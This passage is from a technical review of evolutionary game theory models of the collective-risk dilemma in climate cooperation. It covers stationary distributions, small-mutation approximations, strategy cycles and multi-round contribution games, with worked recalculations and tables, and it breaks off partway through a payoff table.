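Taken literally, Santos and Pacheco's description has members of a failed group lose only their remaining endowments, as in the laboratory, so the cost counts only if the player keeps something. If F(x) is the chance that a cooperator's group fails, the difference in payoffs becomes

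f_C − f_D = b(rΓ(x) − c(1 − rF(x))).

For N = 6 and M = 3, F(x) is the chance that at most one of five companions cooperates, or (1 − x)⁴(1 + 4x). Santos and Pacheco did not publish this version. The figures for it below are a new calculation with their settings:

| Risk | Barrier, published formula | Barrier, literal rule | Coexistence, published formula | Coexistence, literal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
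| 30% | 34% | 26% | 46% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 13% | 63% | 64% |
| 90% | 13% | 4% | 72% | 73% |
| 100% | 12% | none | 74% | 74% |

The coexistence point hardly moves, because few groups fail when most people cooperate. The barrier moves a lot, because nearly all groups fail when cooperators are rare, and a failed contribution costs little if the money would probably have been lost anyway. At 90 per cent risk, a failed contribution costs a tenth of what it does in the published formula. The lowest risk at which cooperation can survive also falls, from 29 to 26 per cent.

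The sign rule of Peña and colleagues confirms that this does not depend on the chosen numbers. As long as r is below 1, contributing to a failed group still costs something, so the signs are the same as before and there are again two mixed equilibria or none. At r = 1, the first entries in the list become zero, and the one remaining sign change, from plus to minus, gives a stable mixture with no barrier. The game then matches the variant Nöldeke and Peña discuss in which players get their money back if the group falls short. That variant also has only one equilibrium with any contributions.

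The difference is larger still in a small population. In the population of 50, with β = 5 and a risk of 90 per cent, the literal rule lets cooperators earn more than defectors once there are four of them, instead of eight. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises from about 1.1 per cent to about 12 per cent. This is above the 2 per cent benchmark, so selection now favours its takeover instead of opposing it.

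The difference between the published formula and the literal rule also matters for comparisons with the 2008 experiment. There the fair share was half the endowment and every member had to pay it, which corresponds to c = 0.5 and M = N = 6. At 90 per cent risk, the published formula requires 89 per cent of the population to cooperate before cooperation grows. The literal rule requires 64 per cent, at which the probability that all five other members cooperate is one in nine.

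The published formula is reasonable for costs that remain after a disaster, such as the debt of a country that borrowed money to cut its emissions. But it overstates the barrier to cooperation in the game as Santos and Pacheco describe it. Correcting this mistake strengthens their conclusion, since cooperation under high risk is easier to start than they calculated.

### Regional agreements or world summits

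Based on the effect of group size, Santos and Pacheco suggest that climate agreements between small groups, perhaps about regional problems where the risk is high and the requirements are tough, may be preferable to world summits. They also argue that chance carries small populations over the barrier, which would make the high barriers of demanding agreements less of a concern.

Pacheco and colleagues go further, arguing that the UN and other worldwide bodies do nothing to improve the chances of solving the climate problem. They base part of this argument on a version of the model with fines for defectors. To study group size, they use group achievement, which is a better measure than the share of cooperators. It is the average fraction of groups that reach the threshold, weighted by the time the population spends in each state. With a threshold of half the group and a population of 100,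 group achievement is highest for small groups at high risk. Their practical example is the Western Climate Initiative, which began with a few US states and later took in Canadian and Mexican provinces.

This advice is hard to apply to climate change because the small groups in the model face separate disasters. If a group of four reaches its own threshold, its members are safe, whatever happens in other groups. That describes villages that each maintain their own dyke reasonably well, but the danger from climate change depends on total emissions, so a region that meets its target is still exposed if the others do not.

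Suppose 48 countries split into twelve groups of four, and each group needs two contributors to avoid its own disaster. With c/r = 0.1, about 80 per cent of the countries, or 38, would cooperate, far more than the 24 contributors that a single group of 48 would need under a proportional threshold. If there is only one disaster, which strikes unless 24 of the 48 contribute, splitting up would not sustain this cooperation, because negotiating in groups of four does not change a country's incentives. At 80 per cent cooperation, the chance that one country's contribution decides the global outcome is about two in a million. Countries would start to defect, and cooperation would fall back to the level of the large group.

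Small agreements may have other advantages, such as easier monitoring or more trust, but the model does not include them. It supports regional agreements where the harm is also regional, but gives no reason to expect them to do better than a world summit against a global danger. The prediction that a summit of everyone must fail also results partly from the copying rule, as the group of 48 shows.

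Tavoni raises another problem in his comment on the review. He finds the evolutionary escape from the climate dilemma promising, but says that uncertainty about the threshold could undermine it. Pacheco and colleagues study this by drawing the threshold at random from a range around its expected value. In their example, groups of eight need four contributors on average, the risk is 60 per cent and c is 0.1. With a known threshold, a player's chance of being pivotal reaches 0.29, above the 0.17 (c/r) that cooperation needs. If the threshold can be anywhere within 2.75 of four, no number of companions makes a player's contribution certain to be decisive. The highest chance of being pivotal then drops to about 0.17, which leaves almost no advantage to cooperating.

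Tavoni points out that neither scientists nor politicians agree on a single threshold of carbon dioxide concentration or temperature for dangerous climate change. He concludes that reducing this uncertainty is itself a public good, which countries would have to provide before they could cooperate effectively. Pacheco and colleagues think short-term agreements could help, because goals for the near future are easier to define. They also concede that their players can only cooperate or defect unconditionally, whereas real people may contribute only if others do.

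## Where a population spends its time when mutations are rare

The coordination barrier xL and the coexistence point xR show which way a population tends to move, but not how long it stays in any state. Chance and mutation can carry it over the barrier in either direction. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that many biological arguments concern the balance between mutation and selection, not the eventual takeover by one type. The stationary distribution describes that balance by giving the long-run share of time the population spends in each state.

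### The full chain

With two strategies, the only thing that changes is the number of cooperators, k, so a population of Z people has Z + 1 possible states. Each step raises or lowers k by one or leaves it alone. In the long run, moves from k to k + 1 must be as frequent as moves from k + 1 to k, since the population cannot cross upwards twice without crossing back down in between. If P(k) is the share of time with k cooperators, this means

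P(k) × T+(k) = P(k + 1) × T−(k + 1),

where T+ and T− include mutation. Starting from P(0), each value follows from the one before, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, write out the resulting formula. Santos and Pacheco obtain the same distribution as the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 of the matrix of transition probabilities, which is the set of shares that one more step leaves unchanged.

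In Santos and Pacheco's example, with 50 people, groups of six and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, cooperators are the majority most of the time if the risk is high. Recalculating their model for a risk of 90 per cent shows how strong the effect is. The most common state has 35 cooperators, the population has between 29 and 41 of them for 91 per cent of the time, and at least half the people cooperate for 99.8 per cent of the time. (These figures, and the others below for this game, are new calculations.)

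Santos and Pacheco add that this holds wherever the population starts, because chance allows it to tunnel through the coordination barrier, which they call "irrelevant". In any model like this one, the stationary distribution doesn't depend on the starting point, because every state can be reached from every other. In practice, what matters is how long the starting point continues to affect the population.

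The same transition probabilities give the average waiting times. A population without cooperators needs about 3,400 steps to reach 25 cooperators, or 68 chances to reconsider per person. Falling back from 35 cooperators to seven, where defectors earn more again, takes about 3.4 billion steps. The population has many cooperators almost all the time because it reaches that state about a million times faster than it leaves it. How long 68 chances per person take depends on the application. For countries that reconsidered their climate policy once a year, they would take 68 years.

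### Frequent mutation and small populations

At a mutation rate of 1 per cent, a population of defectors produces a new cooperator every 100 steps on average. Most new cooperators soon go back to defecting, but another often appears before the last one has gone, and it takes only eight to pass the barrier. Lowering the mutation rate to μ = 0.0001 therefore increases the time to reach 25 cooperators from 3,400 steps to about 880,000, or 17,600 chances per person to change strategy.

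At a lower risk, the mutation rate changes the outcome as well as the waiting time. The table gives the share of time during which at least half of the population cooperates.

| Risk | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.0001 | μ close to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.6% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 50% | 78% | about 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

At 90 per cent risk, cooperation prevails at any of these mutation rates. At 50 per cent risk, it prevails at a mutation rate of 1 per cent but almost disappears at 0.01 per cent. The coexistence point is the same in both cases, but the population leaves it more easily than at 90 per cent risk. When mutations are rare, the population then stays in a state of defection for a very long time.

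Population size also matters, because chance has less influence in a large population. The barrier can be measured by how much less likely the population is to be at the top of it than in the trap below, where most people defect. With 500 people, a risk of 90 per cent and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, the top is only about six times less likely than the trap. With a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent, it is hundreds of millions of times less likely.

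So in the larger population, the randomness of imitation contributes little to crossing the barrier. Mutation at 1 per cent adds so many cooperators that it almost cancels the pull towards defection, and the barrier nearly disappears. Harper and Fryer (2018), in *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations*, find for a related process that population size, mutation rate and selection strength all affect how stable the peaks and troughs of a stationary distribution are. At high risk, Santos and Pacheco's barrier is irrelevant in a population of 50, or in a larger one with a mutation rate of about 1 per cent. With 500 people and rarer mutations, a population that starts with few cooperators will continue to have few for a very long time.

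### The small-mutation limit

With two strategies, a computer can solve the full Markov chain quickly. With more strategies, the number of states grows rapidly. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* has 16 strategies, and even 50 people can be divided among 16 strategies in about 200 trillion ways. The usual solution is the small-mutation limit, in which each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The population then never contains more than two strategies at once and is uniform nearly all the time, so the chain can be reduced to 16 states, one for each strategy.

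Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut gives the right answer as the mutation rate goes to zero. Their theorem covers processes in which individuals can't copy a strategy that nobody uses, and every mixed population eventually becomes uniform. Single mutations must also be enough to link the uniform populations, so that the reduced chain has a single stationary distribution. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, extended the result to more general imitation processes with another proof.

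The calculation has three steps.

1. For each pair of strategies i and j, calculate the fixation probability of a single j-player among i-players.
2. Build a matrix with a row and a column for each strategy. The entry for a move from "everyone plays i" to "everyone plays j" is the probability that a j-mutant appears times its fixation probability. The diagonal entries make each row add up to 1.
3. Find the shares of time that this matrix leaves unchanged, which again form the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

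The matrix describes the embedded Markov chain. The modeller can then calculate any average, such as the average amount of cooperation, by weighting the value in each uniform population by that population's share of time, as *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* does.

If all mutations are equally likely, the mutation rate cancels out, and the share of time the population spends at each strategy depends only on the fixation probabilities. Unequal rates change these shares, however small the rates are. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies and a population of ten, in which one strategy takes 6 per cent of the time when all mutations are equally likely. When players of that strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, its share rises to 87 per cent. Modellers usually assume equal rates because they have no better information, but *The Structure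 of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* allows a separate probability for each pair of strategies.

### Cooperators against defectors

With two strategies, the matrix has two rows. A population of defectors becomes one of cooperators with probability μφ_C per step, where φ_C is the fixation probability of a lone cooperator. The reverse move has probability μφ_D. For the two moves to be equally frequent, the time spent in each state must satisfy

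time in all-cooperate / time in all-defect = φ_C / φ_D = exp(βS),

where S, as before, is the sum of f_C − f_D over all mixed populations.

The formula for S follows from counting the groups a player can land in. Among the other Z − 1 members of the population, the number of cooperators can be anything from 0 to Z − 1. In each of these Z cases, the player has some probability of landing in a group with exactly j cooperating companions. These probabilities sum to Z/N for every j from 0 to N − 1.

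A cooperator's group succeeds if j is at least M − 1, and a defector's if j is at least M. There is one more successful value of j for cooperators than for defectors, which is worth Z/N. The sum over mixed populations leaves out the case where everyone else cooperates and so does the player, which subtracts 1. Each unit of extra success is worth rb, and cooperators pay cb in each of the Z − 1 mixed populations. Therefore

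S = b[r(Z/N − 1) − c(Z − 1)].

The threshold M has dropped out. Santos and Pacheco did not publish this formula, which is a new derivation from their payoffs.

All-cooperate is the more common state when S is positive, which requires r to be greater than c(Z − 1)/(Z/N − 1). For 50 people in groups of six with c = 0.1, the risk must be above 67 per cent. The switch is fairly abrupt at β = 5, with the share of time in all-cooperate rising from 8 per cent at a risk of 60 per cent to 95 per cent at a risk of 75 per cent. With the same Z and c, all-cooperate can be the more common state only in groups of eight or fewer. Groups of 12 would need a risk above 155 per cent, which is impossible.

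If defectors tried cooperating ten times as often as cooperators tried defecting, the ratio of time the population spends cooperating to time it spends defecting would be ten times larger. In groups of six, this would lower the required risk from 67 to 61 per cent.

These results change under the laboratory rule, which makes a failed contribution cheaper. Each failed group then saves a cooperator rcb on average. A cooperator's group fails for M − 1 values of j, so S gains a term

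bcr(M − 1)Z/N,

which does depend on the threshold. The table shows the risk above which all-cooperate is more common, for 50 people, c = 0.1 and a threshold of half the group.

| Group size | Published payoffs | Laboratory rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 43% | 38% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |
| 8 | 93% | 69% |
| 12 | never | 93% |

Under the laboratory rule, high thresholds help cooperation in the long run, because groups that need many contributors fail more often and cooperators avoid part of the loss when their group fails. Small groups do better under both rules.

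### When mutations are not rare enough

The small-mutation limit is useful only if it resembles the model with realistic mutation rates. Wu and colleagues worked out how rare mutations must be for this to hold in two-person games where players copy each other by the Fermi rule. They measured the error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate shares of time spent in each state.

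How rare mutations must be for the approximation to hold depends on whether the two strategies can coexist. If they cannot, the approximation is good when μ is well below 1/(Z ln Z), which is 0.5 per cent for a population of 50. If they can, because each strategy does better when it is rare, μ must be below a quantity of order exp(−Z)/√Z, about 3 in 10²³ for the same population. This condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. It is much stricter because a population at a stable mixture must drift against selection until one strategy disappears, and the time this takes grows exponentially with Z. The stricter bound assumes that selection intensity stays fixed as the population grows. If selection is so weak that Zβ is about 1, the milder bound applies to all games.

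The collective-risk game has a stable mixture at xR. Santos and Pacheco note that fixation can take arbitrarily long when such mixtures exist, so they solve the full chain. Wu and colleagues' expression for the error also applies here, because it works for any process in which the number of players with a strategy changes by one at a time.

In the six-person game at 90 per cent risk, a lone defector among 49 cooperators has a 39 per cent chance of spreading until the population reaches a mixture of about 35 cooperators and 15 defectors. Without further mutations, the population stays around that mixture for about 54,000 steps before it returns to all cooperators. With a mutation rate of μ, it therefore spends about 21,000 × μ steps in mixed populations for every step in all-cooperate. To keep the time in mixed populations below 1 per cent of the time in all-cooperate, μ must be below 5 in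 10 million. This limit is far less strict than the bound of Wu and colleagues, because payoff differences in this game are small, but it is 20,000 times lower than the rate Santos and Pacheco use.

The condition quickly becomes unrealistic as the population grows. Each additional ten people multiply the time the population spends at the mixture by about 2.7. Mutations would have to be more than 10¹⁹ times rarer with 500 people than with 50, and no human population changes its habits that slowly.

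The rare-mutation limit can be seriously wrong. Suppose groups of 12 need only two contributors, with c = 0.1 and certain loss if they fail. In a population of 50, this game has a stable mixture with about 13 cooperators, in which nine groups out of ten succeed. With μ = 0.0001, the population spends about 95 per cent of its time around that mixture. The limit instead predicts that it spends over 99.9 per cent of its time without any cooperators, so that every group fails. Defection takes over only when mutations are much rarer than 1 in 190,000.

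The formula for S is therefore best read as a comparison between two extreme populations. It does not show how often groups reach their target, which usually depends on the mixed populations between those extremes.

### Adding the mixture as a state

Vasconcelos, Santos, Santos and Pacheco proposed a fix in 2017 called hierarchically embedded Markov chains. They still use a small chain, but its states include stable mixtures of strategies as well as uniform populations. The method is hierarchical because it adds these mixtures in stages, starting with mixtures of two strategies and then adding mixtures of more.

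The six-person game at 90 per cent risk is an example with two strategies. The stable mixture, where the gradient of selection changes from positive to negative, is at about 35 cooperators. The chain therefore has three states, in the order all-defect, mixture, all-cooperate. The next step is to calculate how likely the population is to move between neighbouring states.

| Move | Chance per step |
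| --- | --- |
| All-defect to mixture | μ × 1.1% |
| Mixture to all-defect | 1 in 9 billion |
| Mixture to all-cooperate | 1 in 54,000 |
| All-cooperate to mixture | μ × 39% |

The probability of leaving a uniform population depends on the mutation rate μ, because leaving requires a mutation. A population can leave the mixture without one, through a long run of luck in who copies whom, so that probability does not contain μ. The ordinary small-mutation limit ignores this difference because it treats the time spent at the mixture as negligible.

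Finally, balance the moves. The population must leave all-cooperate for the mixture as often as it returns, and likewise for all-defect. The shares of time then depend on μ:

| Mutation rate | All-defect | Mixture | All-cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 2% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 68% | 32% |

As the mutation rate μ goes to zero, the share of time the population spends at the mixture also goes to zero, and the result of Fudenberg and Imhof holds. At a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, the population is most often at the mixture, although in the small-mutation limit it would spend 99.98 per cent of its time in all-cooperate.

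The three-state chain still assumes that mutations are too rare to interfere with a move under way. At Santos and Pacheco's rate of 1 per cent, it predicts about 8,800 steps to get from all-defect to the mixture. In the full chain, getting halfway takes 3,400 steps and the rest is quick, because new cooperators arrive while earlier ones are still around. Mutation rates this high require the full chain or a simulation.

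With two strategies and 50 people, the repair saves little work because the full chain has only 51 states. It becomes useful when there are many strategies. Sixteen strategies form 120 pairs, and each pair has a chain like the one above, which a computer can quickly search for stable mixtures. Mixtures of three or more strategies are harder to find, and if the strategies beat each other in a cycle, the population may keep moving from one to the next.

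## Why cooperation can cycle instead of settling

With two strategies and a fixed risk, the deterministic model cannot cycle. The only variable is the share of cooperators, x, and the equation for dx/dt determines whether x rises, falls or stays constant at each value. In a cycle, x would have to rise through a value and later fall through the same value, which the equation rules out. The share therefore moves in one direction until it reaches a resting point.

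In a finite population, chance makes the share of cooperators, x, rise and fall, but this is not a cycle because the moves in the two directions balance. A cycle requires something besides x to vary, either the share of a third strategy or the risk itself. Researchers use the term for both cases, but the mechanisms differ. With a third strategy, the whole population can switch from one strategy to the next and eventually return to the first. When risk can change, it affects cooperation and cooperation affects it, so both rise and fall.

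### Reading an invasion diagram

An invasion diagram shows the embedded Markov chain, with each node representing a uniform population. An arrow from one node to another means that a single newcomer with the second strategy takes over with a probability above the 1/Z benchmark. If the arrows form a ring, each strategy can be replaced by the next, so none persists for long.

A population can still make a move that has no arrow. The six-person game at 90 per cent risk, with the published payoffs and 50 people, has no arrows because a lone cooperator and a lone defector both fall short of the benchmark. Yet in the small-mutation limit the population spends nearly all its time in all-cooperate, because the move to all-cooperate, though unlikely, is far more likely than the move away from it.

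### Tit-for-tat and its successors

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found a cycle among three strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each of several rounds whether to cooperate. The strategies are always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains the shifts between these strategies for a population of 100 in which players sometimes make mistakes.

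- Tit-for-tat replaces always-defect. Over a long game, a tit-for-tat player earns as much against a defector as defectors earn against each other, and earns more against another tit-for-tat player. A single one takes over with a probability of 1.3 per cent, just above the benchmark of 1 per cent.
- Always-cooperate replaces tit-for-tat. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they can retaliate against each other for a long time. Unconditional cooperators avoid this.
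- Always-defect replaces always-cooperate, because defectors exploit people who never retaliate.

Always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium of the three strategies, meaning that a player who alone switches away from it does worse. But in a finite population, a few tit-for-tat players can become established by chance and then benefit from meeting each other. Imhof and colleagues find that the population can even spend all its time, on average, at tit-for-tat.

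Such results depend on which strategies the modeller allows. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies* also includes a strategy that cooperates only after the other player has defected, so a second strategy could replace always-cooperate. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing the set, starting with the principle that the strategies should be unbiased and computationally equivalent.

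### The option to stay out

In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found that strategies cycle in a public goods game that people can decline to join. They draw groups of five from a population of 100. Abstainers get a safe income of 1. Each cooperator pays 1 into a pool, defectors pay nothing, and everyone who joined gets an equal share of the tripled pool. If only one person wants to join, that person also gets the safe income.

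Each player earns 2 if everyone cooperates but nothing if everyone defects, in which case abstaining is better. Once most people abstain, the few who join play in very small groups. In a group of two, each unit a player contributes returns 1.5 units to that player, compared with 0.6 in a group of five. Contributors then get back more than they put in, so cooperators spread. As they do, the groups grow and defecting becomes profitable again.

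| Uniform population | Replaced by | Chance that one newcomer takes over | Share of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators | Defectors | 8% | 39% |
| Defectors | Abstainers | 25% | 13% |
| Abstainers | Cooperators | 7% | 48% |

Each state has only one likely exit, so the time the population spends in it is inversely proportional to the chance of leaving. The population spends the least time in defection because abstainers replace defectors so easily.

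The cycle is slow. At the mutation rate of 1 in 1,000 that Hauert and colleagues use in their simulations, one lap would take roughly 700 generations, in each of which people have one chance on average to change strategy. The three takeovers account for about 120 of them, and the population spends the rest waiting for a successful newcomer. (The lap time is a new calculation from their figures.)

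Hauert and colleagues then add punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.3 to fine each defector 1. The population consists of punishers 72 per cent of the time, cooperators 14 per cent, abstainers 9 per cent and defectors 5 per cent. Without defectors, punishers and cooperators earn the same, so a population of punishers usually ends when a cooperator takes over by chance, with a probability of 1 in 100. Defectors can then return, and the cycle starts again.

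If people cannot abstain, defectors dominate practically all of the time, even when there are punishers. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* notes that abstainers are seldom common but are essential for sustaining cooperation, because they give the population a way out of defection. Punishing abstainers as well as defectors reduces the punishers' share to 40 per cent, because punishers who have to fine abstainers can rarely spread among them.

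This cycle does not carry over directly to the collective-risk dilemma, because players may be unable to opt out. Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example. Cycling then requires another strategy that can replace defectors, as in the model of an uncertain deadline discussed later.

### When the risk responds to cooperation

A second route to cycles needs only cooperators and defectors. In *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, defectors raise the risk and cooperators lower it. With an endowment of 1, the equations are

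dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rΓ(x) − c)/ε

dr/dt = r(1 − r)(u(1 − x) − x).

The first equation is the usual one for cooperation, where Γ(x) is the chance that a player's contribution decides whether the group succeeds. The smaller ε is, the faster people change their habits relative to how fast the risk changes. The constant u measures how strongly defectors raise the risk relative to how strongly cooperators lower it. The risk rises when the share of cooperators is below u/(1 + u) and falls when it is above.

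What happens near this balance depends on which side of the peak of Γ, at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1), it lies. Above the peak, extra cooperators make each contribution less likely to be decisive, so their share falls back and the system settles. Below the peak, extra cooperators make contributions more likely to be decisive, so their share grows further. The swings then get larger until cooperation collapses. Between these two cases, when

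u = (M − 1)/(N − M),

cooperation and risk can oscillate for ever. The table shows what happens from a favourable start in groups of six that need three contributors, with c = 0.1.

| u | Cooperators at which the risk stops rising | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33% | Cooperation collapses |
| 2/3 | 40% | Cooperation and risk oscillate |
| 2 | 67% | 67% cooperate, with a risk of 61% |
| 4 | 80% | 74% cooperate, with a risk of 100% |

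Cooperation lasts only if defection is harmful enough. When u is low, the risk falls before cooperators are common enough to sustain themselves.

From an unfavourable start, cooperation collapses at any value of u, because the coordination barrier remains even when failure means certain loss. The state with no cooperators and maximum risk is therefore always stable.

The paper also considers an S-shaped response, in which the risk falls once cooperation passes a turning point. By the same rule, cooperation can settle if the turning point is above (M − 1)/(N − 1), oscillates if it is exactly there, and collapses if it is below. The speed ε does not affect these conditions.

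The paper describes the oscillation as a stable limit cycle, a loop that pulls nearby paths towards it. Its evidence is a coefficient that must be negative for such a loop. For the first version of the model, the computed value is about −0.000000014, which could easily be a rounding error. A new calculation shows that the true value is zero. Let ρ = c/Γ(x) be the risk at which contributing breaks even, and let s = ln(r/(1 − r)), which rises and falls with the risk. When u = (M − 1)/(N − M), the two equations combine into

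dρ/ds = (c(N − M)/ε)(ρ − r).

This equation is the same whether cooperators are above or below their share at the peak. As the risk rises again, ρ therefore retraces the values it had while the risk was falling, and every loop closes. The size of the oscillation depends on where the population starts, and a disturbance permanently shifts it to a different loop. For example, with 40 per cent cooperators and ε = 0.1, a starting risk above about 22 per cent leads to an endless oscillation, and a lower one leads to collapse.

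So permanent oscillation in this model requires an exact value of u, and even then the population does not return to its original loop after a disturbance. In a finite population, random copying would keep shifting it between loops until cooperation collapsed.

Chance could also produce a more robust cycle, which does not appear in the equations because they describe an infinite population. After cooperation collapses, the risk rises to its maximum, where the coordination barrier is lowest, at about 12 per cent cooperators. With mutation, a small population can cross that barrier by chance. If u is low, cooperation would then surge, the risk would fall, and cooperation would collapse again. This is an inference from the two models, which nobody appears to have simulated together.

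### Locked into one of several states

When more things respond to each other, the usual result is several stable states instead of a cycle. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* keeps the equation for cooperation and a similar one for risk, and lets the cost vary between a floor and a ceiling:

dc/dt = (c_max − c)(c − c_min)(θ1(1 − x) − θ2x + θ3r − θ4(1 − r)),

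where the θs are positive constants. Defectors and high risk push the cost up, and cooperators and low risk push it down.

In one example, groups of eight need five contributors, and the cost can vary from 5 to 15 per cent of the endowment. At maximum risk, the cost rises when fewer than 80 per cent of people cooperate and falls when more do. The maximum cost holds cooperation at 77 per cent, which keeps the cost at its maximum, while the minimum cost holds cooperation at 86 per cent, which keeps the cost at its minimum. Total defection is also stable, and the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost determine which of the three states the population reaches.

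The paper suggests that a temporary subsidy might move a population into a better state that would last after the subsidy ended. A state with all three quantities at intermediate levels can exist but is never stable. Oscillations appear only in an extended version in which the cost also affects the risk, and they occur in the risk and the cost while everyone defects.

In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let the risk depend on the number of defectors in each group. Besides cooperators and defectors, the model includes protectors, who contribute like cooperators and pay extra for a safeguard. If enough protectors are present, the safeguard reduces the risk for everyone, including defectors. The three strategies spread according to the replicator equation.

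A protector does better than an ordinary cooperator only if the expected loss it avoids by completing the quorum exceeds the extra cost of protecting. This is most likely at intermediate numbers of protectors. In groups of five with a quorum of two, a lone protector cannot activate the safeguard, so making the safeguard more effective does not help the first protectors spread among defectors.

Once the safeguard removes more than about 53 per cent of the risk, however, a stable mixture of defectors and protectors becomes possible. When it removes 70 per cent, the mixture is 55 per cent defectors and 45 per cent protectors. A population of all cooperators is also stable, because a lone defector saves 0.54 units but raises the group's risk of a 4-unit loss from zero to 75 per cent. A population of all defectors is stable too, because a lone cooperator barely reduces a risk that is already close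 to 100 per cent.

The three strategies therefore do not replace one another in a cycle. Cooperators replace protectors when there are no defectors, but a few newcomers cannot take over a population made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Li and colleagues modelled a safeguard that removes 90 per cent of the risk and followed populations from 45,451 starting mixtures. All but one ended in one of the three stable states, and the exception was a population made up entirely of protectors, which did not change. Populations that started with too many defectors ended in total defection.

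Uncertainty about the risk does not create this kind of feedback. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, the risk varies at random between 0 and 100 per cent regardless of what players do. Adaptive players pay to learn the risk but cannot change it. The paper reports neither oscillations nor several stable states. If the population starts with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and adaptive players and nobody mutates, the adaptive players have more than a one-in-three chance of taking over only if the cost of learning the risk is low and they tolerate a moderate level of risk. With mutation, the starting mixture does not affect the long-run outcome.

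## Early or late contributions when the deadline is known

In the models described so far, each player decides once, but the students in the 2008 experiment decided ten times and saw what the others had paid before each new decision. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that splitting a contribution into steps makes cooperation easier. In his example, two parties agree to send a million dollars each to the Red Cross. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, and because both know this, neither wants to pay first. If they instead pay in ten instalments of 100,000 dollars, each can test the other, and a party that stops as soon as the other cheats never loses more than 100,000.

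The argument has a weak point because nobody can punish cheating on the last instalment, so a party that cares only about money would skip it. If both parties expect that, the instalment before it loses its purpose too, and the agreement unravels back to the start. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) describes the solution of the economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews, in which small steps can work if completing the project brings a sudden extra benefit.

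In their example, three people have six 10-cent chips each. Every chip in a joint account pays each person 5 cents, and once the account holds 12 chips, each person gets a 10-cent bonus. With a single round, nobody gives anything. Each chip costs its giver a net 5 cents, so no one would give more than two chips for the bonus, and the group would give at most six of the 12 chips needed.

With four rounds, each person can give one chip per round and stop if anyone else fails to. Someone who keeps to this plan earns 90 cents, while someone who stops in the first, second, third or fourth round earns 70, 75, 80 or 85 cents, respectively. The threat that the others will stop keeps people contributing in the early rounds, and the bonus alone is enough to keep them contributing in the last.

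The collective-risk dilemma has such a jump built in, because reaching the target removes the risk to the money that players have kept.

### Two players and one round

Hilbe and colleagues study the effect of time in a game small enough to solve. Two players each have an endowment E, and the target T is also E. The one-round version has three strategies: defectors give nothing, fair sharers give E/2 and altruists give E. Altruists always end up with nothing and soon disappear.

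A defector can expect (1 − r)E against another defector or a fair sharer. A fair sharer keeps E/2 against another fair sharer and can expect (1 − r)E/2 against a defector. If a share x of the population defects and the rest are fair sharers, the two strategies earn the same when

1 − r = (1 − rx)/2, which gives x = (2r − 1)/r.

Below a risk of 50 per cent there is no tipping point, and defectors always take over. Above it, either defectors or fair sharers take over, depending on their initial shares of the population. At 90 per cent risk, the tipping point is a defector share of 0.89, so fair sharers spread if they make up more than one ninth of the population. Similarly, a student in the 2008 experiment needed a one-in-nine chance that the others would do their part for a fair contribution to be worthwhile. At 60 per cent risk, fair sharers need to make up two thirds of the population.

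Altruists make the start harder because they let defectors keep everything. Fair sharers earn more than defectors only if the share of defectors plus twice the share of altruists is below (2r − 1)/r, so one altruist hurts fair sharers' prospects as much as two defectors.

Hilbe and colleagues ran the replicator equation from 20,000 random mixtures of the three strategies. At 80 per cent risk, 63 per cent of the mixtures ended with everyone paying the fair share. At 90 per cent risk, about a quarter still ended in defection.

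The average payoff is therefore lowest at intermediate risks. At 50 per cent risk, players get half the endowment whatever they do. They also get half when loss is certain, because all populations then learn to cooperate. At 80 per cent risk, the average is about 39 per cent of the endowment, because more than a third of the populations end up defecting and keep a fifth of their money.

### Two players and two rounds

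Now suppose that each player can pay nothing or E/2 in each of two rounds. A strategy has to specify what to do in the first round, what to do in the second if the partner has paid, and what to do in the second if the partner has not. These three yes-or-no choices make eight strategies. Six of them matter most:

- The defector never pays.
- The wait-and-see player pays nothing in the first round, and pays in the second only if the partner also paid nothing.
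- The conditional cooperator pays nothing in the first round, and pays in the second only if the partner has paid.
- The late giver always pays in the second round only.
- The early giver always pays in the first round only.
- The compensator pays in the first round, and pays again if the partner has not.

The other two are the altruist and a player who pays in the first round and again if the partner has paid too.

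The table shows the row player's expected payoff against the column player, with an endowment of 40 euros and a risk of 90 per cent. It follows the rules of the game, so it differs from the published matrix in two of the 64 entries, which are probably misprints.

| | Defector | Wait-and-see | Conditional | Late | Early | Compensator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defector | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
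| Wait-and-see | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| Conditional | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
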